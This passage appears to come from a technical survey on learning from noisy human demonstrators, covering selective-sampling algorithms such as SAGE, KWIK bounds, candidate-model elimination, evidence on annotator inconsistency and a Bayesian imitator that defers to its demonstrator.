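A raw margin doesn't measure how much evidence supports it, so later rules compare the estimated margin with the uncertainty of the estimate. Cavallanti, Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile, in *Learning noisy linear classifiers via adaptive and selective sampling*, analyzed margin-based queries for noisy labels. They found that if no inputs fall close to the boundary, selective querying can learn exponentially faster per label than querying everything. Orabona and Cesa-Bianchi (2011) applied estimated margins to kernel classifiers, which can have curved boundaries.

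Dekel and colleagues' learner queries a label when its estimate of u·x is too close to zero for the sign to be certain. The estimate's uncertainty depends on the input. After 99 queries on one input of length 1, the uncertainty at that input falls to about a tenth of its starting value, apart from a slowly growing factor. The uncertainty at a perpendicular input doesn't fall, because those labels give no information about that direction. So with the same estimate of 0.3, the learner may query the label of an unfamiliar input but not that of a familiar one.

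### SAGE step by step

Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm, SAGE, extends this approach from linear rules to arbitrary classes of functions and more than two actions. In its simplest form, each function f in a class F gives a probability for every action in situation x. The demonstrator's action is random, with probabilities f*(x) for some unknown f* in F. An adversary can choose the situations.

The margin is the gap between the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely actions. If the demonstrator brakes with probability 0.7, steers with probability 0.2 and accelerates with probability 0.1, the margin is 0.5. T_ε is the number of rounds on which the true margin is at most ε. The benchmark for the learner is a rule that always takes the demonstrator's most likely action.

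SAGE relies on a regression oracle, which is any online method for estimating the probabilities from the labels seen so far. The oracle's total squared error may exceed that of the best function in F by at most Reg. For a finite class, Reg is of order log|F|, and for linear functions of d variables it is of order d log T. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Set a tolerance Ψ based on Reg and on δ, the acceptable probability of failure.
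2. When a situation x arrives, take the action that the current estimate fₜ considers most likely.
3. Find all functions in F whose squared differences from the oracle's past estimates, added up over the queried rounds, are at most Ψ. The confidence width Δₜ is the largest distance between fₜ(x) and the probabilities that any of these functions gives for x.
4. Query the demonstrator's action if the margin of fₜ(x) is at most 2Δₜ.
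5. After a query, pass the label to the oracle, which produces a new estimate. Otherwise keep the current one.

Suppose the estimated probabilities of two actions are 0.8 and 0.2 and the width Δₜ is 0.1. The margin of 0.6 exceeds 2Δₜ = 0.2, so SAGE doesn't query. If the estimates are 0.55 and 0.45 with the same width, the margin is only 0.1, so SAGE queries. With probability at least 1 − δ, f* is among the functions in step 3 on every round. The true probabilities then differ from the estimates by at most Δₜ, so a margin above 2Δₜ guarantees that the learner has picked the demonstrator's most likely action.

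Apart from constants and logarithms, SAGE's regret is at most

εT_ε + Reg/ε,

and its number of queries is at most

T_ε + Reg · E/ε²,

where E is the eluder dimension at a scale proportional to ε. The designer doesn't have to choose ε. Both bounds hold for every ε at once, so the best value for each one counts. The table gives an example with 1,000 functions, 10,000 rounds and an eluder dimension of 10, taking Reg to be log 1,000, or about 6.9. The values of T_ε are made up.

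| ε | T_ε | Regret bound | Query bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 143 | more than 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 300 | 99 | 7,200 |
| 0.3 | 1,000 | 323 | 1,770 |
| 0.5 | 3,000 | 1,514 | 3,280 |

In this example, the regret is at most about 99 and the learner makes at most about 1,770 queries. If every situation had a margin above 0.3, the T_ε terms would disappear and neither bound would grow with the length of the run, again ignoring logarithms.

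However, the omitted constants are large. With 1,000 functions, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, the paper's formula gives a tolerance Ψ of about 1,000. If the demonstrator faces the same situation repeatedly and picks the same one of two actions 80% of the time, SAGE may need about 11,000 labels before it stops querying. With a standard statistical bound that allows for 10,000 repeated checks, about 70 labels would be enough. A designer could use a much smaller tolerance but would lose the formal guarantee.

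### Why only the queries depend on the eluder dimension

SAGE can have low regret even for a class with a huge eluder dimension. The learner chooses between two actions and makes mistakes only on rounds where it queries the label. If it makes a mistake where the true margin is above ε, its estimate of the difference between the two probabilities must be off by more than ε. The oracle's total squared error on queried rounds is at most about Reg, so these mistakes happen at most about Reg/ε² times and add at most about Reg/ε to the regret. Each mistake where the margin is at most ε adds at most ε to the regret.

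The learner may request a label even when its estimate is correct, because another function that fits the data might give a different answer. The number of requests therefore depends on the eluder dimension. This dimension is large for singletons, functions that are positive at exactly one point, even though a learner that always predicts negative rarely errs on them.

Sekhari and colleagues proved that if an algorithm has low regret on every problem with margin ζ/2, it must make a number of queries at least proportional to S/ζ² on some problem with margin ζ, where S is a version of the star number. Their example, for T rounds, is a class of √T functions for which any algorithm that makes fewer than √T queries has a regret of at least √T on some problem. With 10,000 rounds, the class has 100 functions, and an algorithm that makes fewer than 100 queries has a regret of at least 100 on some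 problem.

The upper and lower bounds can still be far apart. Thresholds have a star number of 2 but a large eluder dimension, so the lower bound does not rule out an algorithm that learns them with far fewer queries than SAGE's upper bound.

The regret bound also depends on what the demonstrator reveals. The guarantee is weaker when the demonstrator tells the learner only whether its action matched theirs, instead of showing the right action. When several actions remain plausible, the learner has to try them, so it can take a wrong action even if its current best guess is right. In this variant, the eluder dimension appears in the margin-based regret bound too. A separate bound of order √(KT·Reg) for K actions limits regret when the eluder dimension is large.

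### Trading mistakes for queries on random inputs

With random inputs, an assumption about how often margins are small turns SAGE's bounds into growth rates. Suppose the probability of a margin of at most ε is at most proportional to ε^ρ. For a variant of SAGE designed for random inputs, regret over T rounds then grows like T^(1/(ρ+2)) and the number of queries like T^(2/(ρ+2)), apart from factors that depend on the class. With ρ = 2 and 10,000 rounds, these expressions equal 10 and 100. With ρ = 0, which puts no restriction on small margins, they equal 100 and 10,000, so there may be no saving. The analysis assumes the margin condition and does not show whether people's decisions satisfy it.

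A designer may also accept more mistakes in return for fewer queries. *Toward a General Theory of Online Selective Sampling* (2021), by Hanneke and Yang, studies the best possible trade-off for random inputs. They examine how the numbers of mistakes and queries can grow with T, both for general classes of finite VC dimension and for examples built to show particular features. They note that researchers know much less about this problem than about active learning from a fixed pool of inputs.

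Learning a threshold from noise-free labels illustrates the trade-off between queries and errors. Suppose a learner queries only when an input falls in the gap between the known labels, where the cautious threshold learner would abstain, and places its own cut in the middle of that gap. After n random inputs, a new one falls in the gap with probability at most 2/(n + 1). From round 1,001 to round 10,000, the learner is expected to make at most five queries and to err on no more than half of them. If it stops querying after round 1,000, the gap stays the same size, and the learner can expect up to about nine errors in the remaining 9,000 rounds. Stopping saves about five queries but adds perhaps seven errors.

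### Errors without a warning

None of these guarantees meets the KWIK standard. The label-efficient bounds limit total or expected errors but allow errors on rounds when the learner doesn't query. With 1,000 labels spread at random over 10,000 rounds, about nine errors in ten go unnoticed. The voting and Perceptron rules query more often when a decision looks close, so a confident error is even less likely to be noticed. An imitator that used one of these rules could keep its error rate low without being able to tell the demonstrator which of its actions to check.

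With high probability, SAGE makes wrong choices only on rounds when it queries. As specified, it acts before seeing the label, so the demonstrator learns of a doubtful action too late to prevent it. If an imitator used the same test but deferred to the demonstrator whenever SAGE would query, then with probability 1 − δ every action it took alone would be the demonstrator's most likely one. This guarantee requires f* to be in the class and the demonstrator's actions to follow the probability model.

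However, the number of deferrals would have no fixed limit of the kind a KWIK bound provides. If the demonstrator is equally likely to turn left or right at some junction, the true margin is zero. SAGE may then query every time the junction comes up, because no number of labels will reveal a more likely turn. T_ε counts all these visits, and an adversary can make them as frequent as it likes. A KWIK learner that estimates probabilities could stop asking once it knew that each turn had a probability close to one half.

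## Can a learner know when it has learned a random demonstrator's probabilities?

A driver who turns left at a junction on Monday may turn right on Tuesday, even if nothing the car can observe has changed. Enumeration fails here because it assumes that a fixed rule produces every label. One left turn and one right turn from the same observation eliminate every rule in the class, and the only conclusion left is that the true rule is outside it.

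To imitate a driver whose choices are random exactly, a learner must learn how often the driver takes each action. Its hypotheses therefore assign probabilities to actions, and a single observation rarely rules out a hypothesis. Suppose one hypothesis gives a left turn a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5. A right turn is five times as likely under the second hypothesis but possible under both, so seeing one rules out neither. The learner has to collect observations until one hypothesis fits so much worse than the other that chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

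### Estimating a single probability

The simplest noisy problem that Li and colleagues solve is a biased coin with an unknown probability p of heads. The learner abstains on the first T tosses and from then on predicts p̂, the share of those tosses that came up heads. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent observations strays from its expected value, gives

P(|p̂ − p| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Tε²).

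Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for T gives the KWIK bound:

B(ε, δ) = (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ).

With δ = 0.05, this is 185 abstentions for ε = 0.1 and 18,445 for ε = 0.01. Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the number needed, and for a fair coin about half as many tosses would be enough. But ten times the precision still takes 100 times as many labels. If the learner could see p itself after abstaining, it would need to abstain only once.

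At the evenly split junction where SAGE may never stop querying, the coin learner with ε = 0.1 stops after 185 deferrals.

If the driver has five possible actions, each observation helps estimate all five frequencies, and 265 observations are enough to estimate them all to within 0.1. Unrelated situations need more observations because data from one doesn't help with another. With 100 separate junctions and two possible turns at each, the learner needs 415 observations per junction, or 41,500 in total. At ten observations a day, that takes more than 11 years.

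The calculation also assumes that the turns are independent and that p never changes. A driver who strictly alternates between left and right is perfectly predictable, but the coin learner's estimate of p will approach one half. The learner also counts accidental turns as deliberate choices.

### Probabilities that follow a linear rule

A learner needs fewer labels if it can generalize from one situation to another. Strehl and Littman, in *Online Linear Regression and Its Application to Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the expected label of input x is θ·x, where θ is an unknown vector. If the label is 1 when the driver turns left and 0 otherwise, θ·x is the probability of a left turn. Each input may depend in any way on the earlier inputs and labels.

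Without noise, a learner could predict the label of any new input that was a linear combination of inputs it had labels for. Noise in those labels can make the prediction very inaccurate. For example, [0, 1] is 100 times the difference between [1, 0.01] and [1, 0], so the learner would predict 100 times the difference between their labels, and an error of 0.1 in one label would become an error of 10 in the prediction.

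Strehl and Littman's learner therefore writes each new input as a combination of past inputs, using the smallest coefficients it can. If it has seen the same input 100 times, each coefficient is 1/100 and most of the noise averages out. The learner abstains if the coefficients are too large or if the input points in a direction where it has hardly any data. For d variables, the KWIK bound is of order d³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithms, compared with d when there is no noise.

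*Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (Walsh, Szita and colleagues, 2009) reduces this bound to about d/ε⁴ with a simpler test. The learner keeps a matrix Q that shrinks as data accumulate, and it abstains if the vector Qx is longer than a threshold α. The sum of Q's diagonal entries starts at d and never falls below zero. Each abstention lowers the sum by at least α²/2, so the learner abstains at most 2d/α² times. This is of order d/ε⁴ because α has to be of order ε².

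That count is sound, but the proof that the predictions are accurate has a gap. It uses the same argument to limit how many predictions the learner makes at each level of uncertainty, which works only if Q also shrinks on rounds when the learner predicts. A KWIK learner gets no label on those rounds and leaves Q unchanged. The proof therefore supports the bound only for a learner that sees every label.

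Russo and Van Roy's confidence widths can avoid this. They bound the number of inputs whose width exceeds ε by about β/ε² times the eluder dimension. For linear functions, β and the eluder dimension are both of order d, apart from logarithms, so a learner that abstains on those inputs has a KWIK bound of about d²/ε². With ten variables and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10,000 abstentions, compared with ten million for d³/ε⁴.

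### Choosing among candidate models

A designer may instead have several complete models of the demonstrator but not know which is right. In *The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem and Its Application to Structure Learning*, Diuk, Li and Leffler (2009) compare this to moving to a town with k weather forecasters, one of whom always gives the true probability of rain. The newcomer hears all the forecasts but sees only whether it rains.

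Estimating the frequency of rain separately for every kind of day could take at least one label per possible input. The learner can avoid this by giving each model a squared error of (h(x) − z)², where h(x) is the model's probability and z is 1 if it rains and 0 if not. When the true probability is p, the expected squared error is

p(1 − p) + (h(x) − p)².

The true model therefore has the lowest expected error on every input, whichever inputs an adversary picks. If p is 0.7, a model that gives 0.5 falls behind by an average of 0.04 per round. The algorithm works as follows:

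1. Collect the remaining models' probabilities for the new input.
2. If they all lie within ε of one another, predict the midpoint between the highest and the lowest.
3. Otherwise abstain and see the label. For every two models that differ by at least ε/2, update the difference between their total squared errors.
4. Once two models have been compared m times in this way, drop the one with the larger error. The number m is of order (1/ε²) ln(k/δ).

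The bound is of order (k/ε²) ln(k/δ) abstentions. Diuk and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor, because an adversary can arrange the inputs so that the learner must eliminate the k − 1 wrong models one at a time. For 1,000 models, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the expression is about a million, whereas enumeration needs at most 999 abstentions for 1,000 noise-free rules.

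If the models are themselves still learning, the algorithm runs a KWIK learner for each one, as the union learner does for noise-free labels. The noisy union algorithm in Li and colleagues' paper is an earlier version of the same idea. In its analysis for two learners, the squared differences between their predictions have to add up to 8 ln(3/δ), or about 33 when δ = 0.05, before the algorithm can tell them apart. That takes 52 labels if one always predicts 0.9 and the other 0.1, but 3,276 if their predictions always differ by only 0.1.

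The formula for m gives hundreds of comparisons at ε = 0.1, even before constants are included, but a much smaller m may work in practice. Diuk and colleagues tested the method in a simulated stock market, where the candidates were different assumptions about which variables affect each stock. They set m by trial and error, and seven comparisons were enough for the learner to do about as well as one that knew the right structure from the start. However, a threshold found this way has no guarantee, and finding it requires a simulation in which failures are harmless.

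### Can any noise-free learner be converted?

Li and colleagues asked in 2008 whether some general scheme could adapt a KWIK learner for noise-free labels to noisy ones. The answer depends on how general the scheme has to be.

The limit on how often confidence widths exceed ε, which *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* also derives, gives a noisy KWIK bound for every finite class. It also gives one for infinite classes that have a finite eluder dimension at scale ε and that a finite set of functions can approximate closely. Besides linear functions, *The Best of Both Worlds* (2022) lists polynomials of bounded degree among the classes with bounded eluder dimension.

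No scheme whose bound depends only on the noise-free bound can work for every class. For example, a class might have 1,000 rules for 1,000 situations. Under rule i, the probability of braking is one half in situation i and zero in the others, plus i trillionths in every situation. Without noise, the learner abstains once, sees the exact probability, and identifies the rule from its last digits, so the KWIK bound is 1. A learner that sees only whether the driver braked can't detect such small differences. If the situations arrive in order, each new one might be the one where the probability is about one half. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learner must abstain with a probability of about 95% or more each time, or roughly 950 times in all on average.

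The noise-free learner succeeds here only because its labels are infinitely precise. A conversion therefore has to use some property of the class that survives noise, such as the eluder dimension at scale ε, which is 999 in this example.

### Which part of the demonstrator's behavior to reproduce

The coin learner and SAGE behave differently at the evenly split junction because they have different targets. SAGE targets the demonstrator's most likely action, as does Dekel and colleagues' selective sampler. Label-efficient prediction in effect has the same target when each wrong prediction counts as one error, because an expert that always predicts the most likely action has the lowest expected loss.

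Learning the demonstrator's most likely action can be much easier than learning its probabilities. If a driver turns left at an intersection 90% of the time, a dozen observations will almost certainly show that left is the more common turn, while estimating the probability to within 0.01 may take thousands. But an imitator that always takes the most likely action doesn't behave like the demonstrator. If the driver turns left 60% of the time, the imitator will turn left on all of its next ten visits, while the driver has only a 0.6% chance of doing so.

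Nearly even choices are the hard case for this target. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) lets the learner decline to choose when the two labels are almost equally likely. With this option, for finite classes with a finite eluder dimension, the number of labels it needs no longer grows as the permitted error shrinks. Unlike a KWIK learner, which abstains because it doesn't yet know the probabilities, this learner may abstain because it knows they are close to one half.

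KWIK learning with numerical outputs aims to estimate the demonstrator's probabilities, so that an imitator can draw its actions at random from the estimated distribution. An error of at most ε on each action's probability keeps the imitator close to the demonstrator on any one step when there are few actions, but may not when there are many. Suppose a demonstrator uses 1,000 actions equally often, so each has a probability of 0.001. An imitator that gives 100 of them a probability of 0.01 and the rest zero is within 0.01 on every action, yet it never takes the other 900, which make up 90% of the demonstrator's behavior.

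Mistake-bounded learning with abstention reaches neither target when the demonstrator acts at random. It assumes that a rule determines each label, with at most a few exceptions. A driver who departs from their usual turn 40% of the time soon exceeds any fixed limit on exceptions.

Learning the probabilities of whole courses of events, such as a drive that ends in a collision, is harder, and none of the four frameworks guarantees it directly. Errors can add up from step to step. If the imitator's distribution puts at most 0.01 of its probability in the wrong place on each step, then over n steps the probability of any event can be off by at most 0.01n. By 100 steps this bound reaches 1, so it no longer guarantees anything.

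### Actions the demonstrator never takes

Suppose the demonstrator never runs a red light, but the imitator runs each one with probability 0.01. That probability is off by only 0.01, but the chance that the imitator runs at least one of n red lights is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 lights and more than 99.99% for 1,000.

A KWIK learner can keep making such an error forever. Suppose ε is 0.02 and two models remain, one giving the action a probability of zero and the other 0.02. They are close enough to count as agreeing, so Diuk and colleagues' algorithm predicts 0.01 and doesn't ask. Arbital's version outputs one of the agreeing predictions, which could be 0.02. The coin learner avoids the problem because it assigns zero probability to any action it has never seen. Learners that average over models or generalize from other situations are at risk, and an imitator can hardly avoid generalizing.

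SAGE's limit on total squared error wouldn't expose the problem either, because a thousand errors of 0.01 add only 0.1 to the total. With 1,000 candidate functions, the limit is on the order of 7.

The opposite error can be just as serious. If a demonstrator calls a supervisor in 1% of cases and the imitator estimates that probability as zero, the error is again 0.01. The imitator will never call a supervisor, while the demonstrator would almost certainly call at least once in 1,000 cases.

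To keep the chance of a forbidden action below 5% over 1,000 steps, its probability on each step must be no more than about 0.00005. Estimating a probability that precisely with the coin bound takes about 738 million labels. Showing only that an action is rare takes far fewer, because an action with a probability of 0.00005 or more has at most a 5% chance of never appearing in 60,000 observations. But all 60,000 must come from the same situation, unless the designer trusts a model to pool observations from different situations. A designer can also make the imitator deliberately underestimate the probability of each action and defer to the demonstrator with the remaining probability, as one Bayesian scheme does.

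## Do the noise assumptions match the errors that people make?

Label-efficient prediction allows any sequence of labels, but the other frameworks limit how labels can be wrong. The table lists the usual conditions when there are two possible labels. Here h*(x) is the correct label for input x, and y is the label the demonstrator gives.

| Condition | Formula |
|---|---|
| No noise | y = h*(x) |
| Fixed flip rate | P(y ≠ h*(x)) = η for every x, with η below 1/2 |
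| Bounded (Massart) noise | P(y ≠ h*(x)) ≤ η for every x, with η below 1/2 |
| Tsybakov condition | P(margin(x) ≤ ε) ≤ cε^ρ for every ε between 0 and 1 |
| Fresh draws from a model in the class | P(y = k), given x and all earlier rounds, equals f*ₖ(x), with f* in the class |

If the demonstrator gives the wrong label with probability η(x), the margin is 1 − 2η(x), so a flip rate of 0.2 means a margin of 0.6. Bounded noise keeps every margin above some positive minimum. The Tsybakov condition lets margins come arbitrarily close to zero but limits how often they do, and a larger ρ means fewer small margins. The fresh-draws condition requires a second label for the same case to be an independent draw with the same error probability, but it puts no limit on margins. SAGE relies on fresh draws, and its bounds depend on how many margins are small.

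### How close cases add to the queries

The Tsybakov condition is what gives SAGE's variant for random inputs its T^(2/(ρ+2)) growth in queries. The full bound from Sekhari and colleagues also depends on R, the regression oracle's regret multiplied by the disagreement coefficient. Balancing its two terms, T_ε and R/ε², and leaving out constants and logarithms, gives about

R^(ρ/(ρ+2)) · T^(2/(ρ+2)).

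The table takes R to be 70 and T to be a million.

| ρ | Cases with a margin of 0.1 or less | Power of T | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01% | 1/3 | 1,700 |
| 1 | 10% | 2/3 | 41,000 |

A run ten times as long would need about twice as many queries if ρ = 4 and nearly five times as many if ρ = 1. The value of ρ depends on the demonstrator and the job.

### How often people contradict themselves

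Most of the evidence comes from annotators, people who label data for machine learning. Researchers give them the same items again after a delay and compare the answers. The results are only a rough guide to the errors that demonstrators make in their own jobs.

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, had 16 crowdworkers label 50 texts in each of four tasks, then relabel them two weeks later. The researchers chose texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so their figures probably overstate inconsistency on ordinary texts.

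| Task | Agreement with oneself | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Does a word refer to something? | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| Overall | 74.2% | 66.7% |

Even the most consistent person gave the same answer only 81.5% of the time.

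In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers to these 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot responses after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. When their first preference had been slight, they did so 58.6% of the time.

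People contradict themselves less often on some tasks than on others. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two texts were on a five-point scale, and every repeated rating was within one point of the original, although this is a lenient test of consistency. Still, none of these results fit the no-noise condition, under which enumeration would discard the true rule after a single wrong answer.

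### Errors concentrate on hard cases

Keswani and colleagues found that people were least consistent on pairs where several considerations favored each patient. A fixed flip rate doesn't fit this finding, because it would make errors equally likely on easy and hard cases.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, found a much larger effect in 3,814 labels from four annotators, who judged whether one sentence follows from another. If the consensus is taken as correct, their estimates imply that a typical annotator errs on about 6% of clear items and 35% of ambiguous ones. However, they used the same labels to identify the ambiguous items, which produces part of that gap.

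Bounded noise allows error rates to vary, as long as the right label is always the more likely one. An experiment casts doubt on this assumption too. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports, with errors planted by the researchers. People caught 82% of the wrong digits and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the accounting rules. In one table the figure was correct, but only 21% of people accepted it. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference.

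If each label came from a random member of this group, no η below 1/2 would cover the harder tables. A single demonstrator could be right or wrong nearly every time, depending on whether they know the accounting rule or have misunderstood it. Beck and colleagues showed each person each table only once, so they couldn't measure how often one person would mislabel the same table.

### Two repeats can't settle the Tsybakov condition

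The Tsybakov condition is harder to check because it concerns how common close cases are. If a person chooses between two labels afresh each time, with margin m, the chance of giving the same label twice is (1 + m²)/2. Suppose people repeat their label 75% of the time overall, close to what Abercrombie and colleagues found for offensive language. Every case might have a margin of 0.71, so that the person gives the less common answer 15% of the time. The rate would also be 75% if the person were certain about half the cases and tossed a coin on the rest.

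SAGE would eventually stop querying under the first possibility, but under the second it might query on half of all rounds forever. Labeling each case twice wouldn't distinguish the two, because the person's labels would agree on 75% of cases under both. If the person labeled each case ten times, they would give the same label every time on about 21% of cases under the first possibility and 50% under the second.

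Keswani and colleagues collected up to ten answers per pair, but only for six pairs, which they chose to cover a range of difficulty. Estimating ρ for a real demonstrator would require sampling cases from that person's actual work and asking them about each case many times, preferably without them noticing the repetition.

### Repeated labels are not fresh draws

If everyone drew labels from the same probabilities, people would agree with themselves no more often than with other people. In Abercrombie and colleagues' data, they agree with themselves more often on every task, and the gap is 14 percentage points for judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) found the same pattern when six annotators scored images again after five months. Their new scores had a rank correlation of 0.788 with their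 earlier scores, higher than the correlation between people. So a learner shouldn't treat labels pooled from several people as draws from one person's model.

One person's labels may not come from a fixed model either. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and found that the models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. The trend was weak overall (a correlation of −0.12). But in three of four tests on the 153 participants with the least stable answers and models, a model trained on one session made more errors the further ahead it had to predict.

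There is less evidence on fatigue, and it is less direct. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), annotators labeled batches of tweets, each at their own pace. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.98 for tweets they all labeled within a minute of each other and about 0.65 for tweets labeled more than a day apart. Agreement also fell in later batches, which had longer gaps. The paper attributes the longer gaps to academic pressure on the annotators, so fatigue may have contributed, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the passage of time.

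Keswani and colleagues found that, over several sessions, two groups of participants (196 people in all) tended to rely on fewer and fewer facts about the patients. This may be another sign of fatigue, or the participants may have made up their minds about what matters.

Showing people suggestions has a much clearer effect. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people tagged quotations from community discussions by theme, with five people per quotation. Their majority labels overlapped with a language model's by 40% when they worked unaided, and by 81% to 87% when they could see the model's suggestions.

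An imitator that shows its guess when it queries may therefore get that guess back as a label and count it as confirmation. The same can happen if it acts first and asks afterwards, because its action reveals the guess. Deferring avoids this, provided the imitator doesn't show its guess.

### Errors that repetition doesn't remove

Repetition works well against independent errors. With a flip rate of 0.2, the majority of 15 labels for the same case is wrong only about 0.4% of the time. Chew and colleagues' model shows where this breaks down. It splits the error that person i makes on item j at time t into three parts:

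error = βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ.

Here βⱼ is the difficulty of the item, ρᵢ is the person's lasting tendency (unrelated to Tsybakov's ρ), and σᵢⱼₜ is momentary noise such as distraction. Asking the same person again averages out only σ, while asking other people can also average out ρ if their tendencies differ. Neither removes β, the part of the error that everyone shares.

Suppose a clerk should approve a certain kind of form. An inattentive clerk rejects it 40% of the time, and a clerk who has misread the rule rejects it 90% of the time. The margins are 0.2 and 0.8. The number of labels needed to identify the more common answer grows with 1/margin², so the learner needs about 16 times as many labels from the inattentive clerk, but it ends up with the right answer. The mistaken clerk's labels look much less noisy, so the learner soon stops asking and is confident in the wrong answer. Persistent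 errors therefore matter most, because a query rule based on uncertainty overlooks them and uses its labels on harmless errors instead.

Consistency checks miss it too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", and whose ratings are therefore stable but measure the wrong thing. Still, when Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent annotators from ratings of AI responses, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, which suggests that the inconsistent answers had not canceled out.

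Errors also persist when people review their own work. The four annotators in *VariErr NLI* (2024), the source of Chew and colleagues' data, later judged whether their own and one another's labels made sense. Of the 153 "neutral" labels that were rejected, 92 were rejected only by other annotators, while the people who had given those labels stood by them.

### Learning from several demonstrators

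Other people can catch errors that a demonstrator never notices, and some selective samplers with guarantees learn from several demonstrators. Dekel, Gentile and Sridharan introduced this setting in 2012, and Sekhari and colleagues extended it to general function classes. For example, one demonstrator might know chess openings and another endgames. The learner fits a separate model to each of M demonstrators, and each query returns a label from all of them. A known aggregation rule combines the demonstrators' probabilities into the policy the learner must match.

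The choice of rule can decide the answer. Suppose three drivers would brake with probabilities 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45.

| Aggregation rule | How it works here | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random demonstrator | average probability of braking is 0.6 | brake |
| Majority | two of the three lean against braking | don't brake |
| Majority of confident demonstrators, margin above 0.5 | only the first driver counts | brake |

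The third rule comes from Dekel and colleagues. It suits demonstrators with different strengths, because those who are unsure drop out.

For selective sampling, Sekhari and colleagues' general bound on regret is of order

T_ε + (Reg₁ + … + Reg_M)/ε²,

where Reg_m is the oracle's regret for demonstrator m. T_ε now counts the rounds on which errors of up to ε in the estimated models could change the combined answer. For one demonstrator the bound was εT_ε + Reg/ε. With 1,000 candidate functions per demonstrator and ε = 0.3, the second term is about 230 for three demonstrators and 23 for one. A better bound is available if small changes in the demonstrators' probabilities change the combined probabilities only slightly. This holds for a random choice of demonstrator but not for a majority vote, which can flip suddenly.

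These guarantees compare the learner with the combined policy, which may itself be wrong. On the table that 21% of Beck and colleagues' participants judged correctly, a majority of five random participants would be right about 7% of the time, and a majority of 11 about 1.5%. Counting only confident demonstrators could make the combined policy wrong more often. This method measures confidence by how consistently a person chooses one answer, so a clerk who has misread the rule counts as confident and an inattentive one doesn't.

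Extra demonstrators also multiply the work. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports that ratings of AI responses need three or four raters for moderate reliability, and that good reliability costs about nine times as much as a single rater. Reliability here means that another panel would give similar averages, which would also happen if both panels shared a misconception.

### When a mistake is a faithful sample

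Whether a label is an error depends on what the learner is for. A system meant to make correct decisions should not copy the clerk who misreads the rule, but a system meant to imitate the clerk exactly should. The imitator should also reproduce occasional slips at the rate the clerk makes them. In the opening table, "fresh draws from a model in the class" is the only condition that fits exact imitation, because it makes variation part of what is learned, while the others measure variation against a right answer.

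Many labels that a group would count as errors may be faithful in this sense. Chew and colleagues repeated their analysis, counting a label as an error only if the person who gave it later rejected it. Ambiguous items had roughly nine times the odds of error of clear items when labels were judged against the consensus, but about a third lower odds when they were judged by the annotators' own standards. Annotators disagreed with one another on the ambiguous items but mostly stood by their own labels.

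For an exact imitator, a persistent mistake does no harm, but combining several demonstrators is harmful because the result may match none of them. A label is wrong only if it differs from what the person would have done unasked, for instance because a suggestion swayed them or because they take less care over a hypothetical case than a real one. Labels given carelessly because of tiredness may or may not be wrong in this sense. If the clerk is careless late in the day, an exact imitator should be too, but only late in the day, so its inputs have to include the time. But if the clerk is careless only when labeling old cases for the learner, the labels are wrong because they don't reflect how the clerk normally works.

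A further difficulty is that people change their minds. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one or neither, and they note that choices alone rarely reveal why someone changed. An exact imitator needs at least a date for its target, because the clerk may judge differently today than last spring, and labels from one time would then be errors if used to learn the other.

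## How do worst-case counts compare with Bayesian query bounds?

An imitator can allow for a demonstrator's fatigue and changes of mind only if its hypotheses can depend on the whole history. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) study an imitator whose hypotheses are policies that give each action a probability based on that history. The policy class can be infinite as long as it is countable, so it can include every program that computes a policy in linear time.

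No KWIK learner has a finite bound on a class that large. The imitator instead gives each policy a prior weight, and its guarantee depends on the true policy's prior weight.

### Acting only on the probability that plausible policies share

The designer chooses a number α between 0 and 1, and the imitator then works as follows:

1. Start with prior weights that add up to 1. Whenever the demonstrator acts, multiply each policy's weight by the probability it gave to that action, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again. The imitator's own actions leave the weights alone.
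2. Rank the policies by weight. Keep a policy if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the policies ranked above it. The policies that remain form the top set.
3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any policy in the top set gives it. Take the action with that probability.
4. Query with whatever probability is left over. A query here means deferring, so the demonstrator picks the action.

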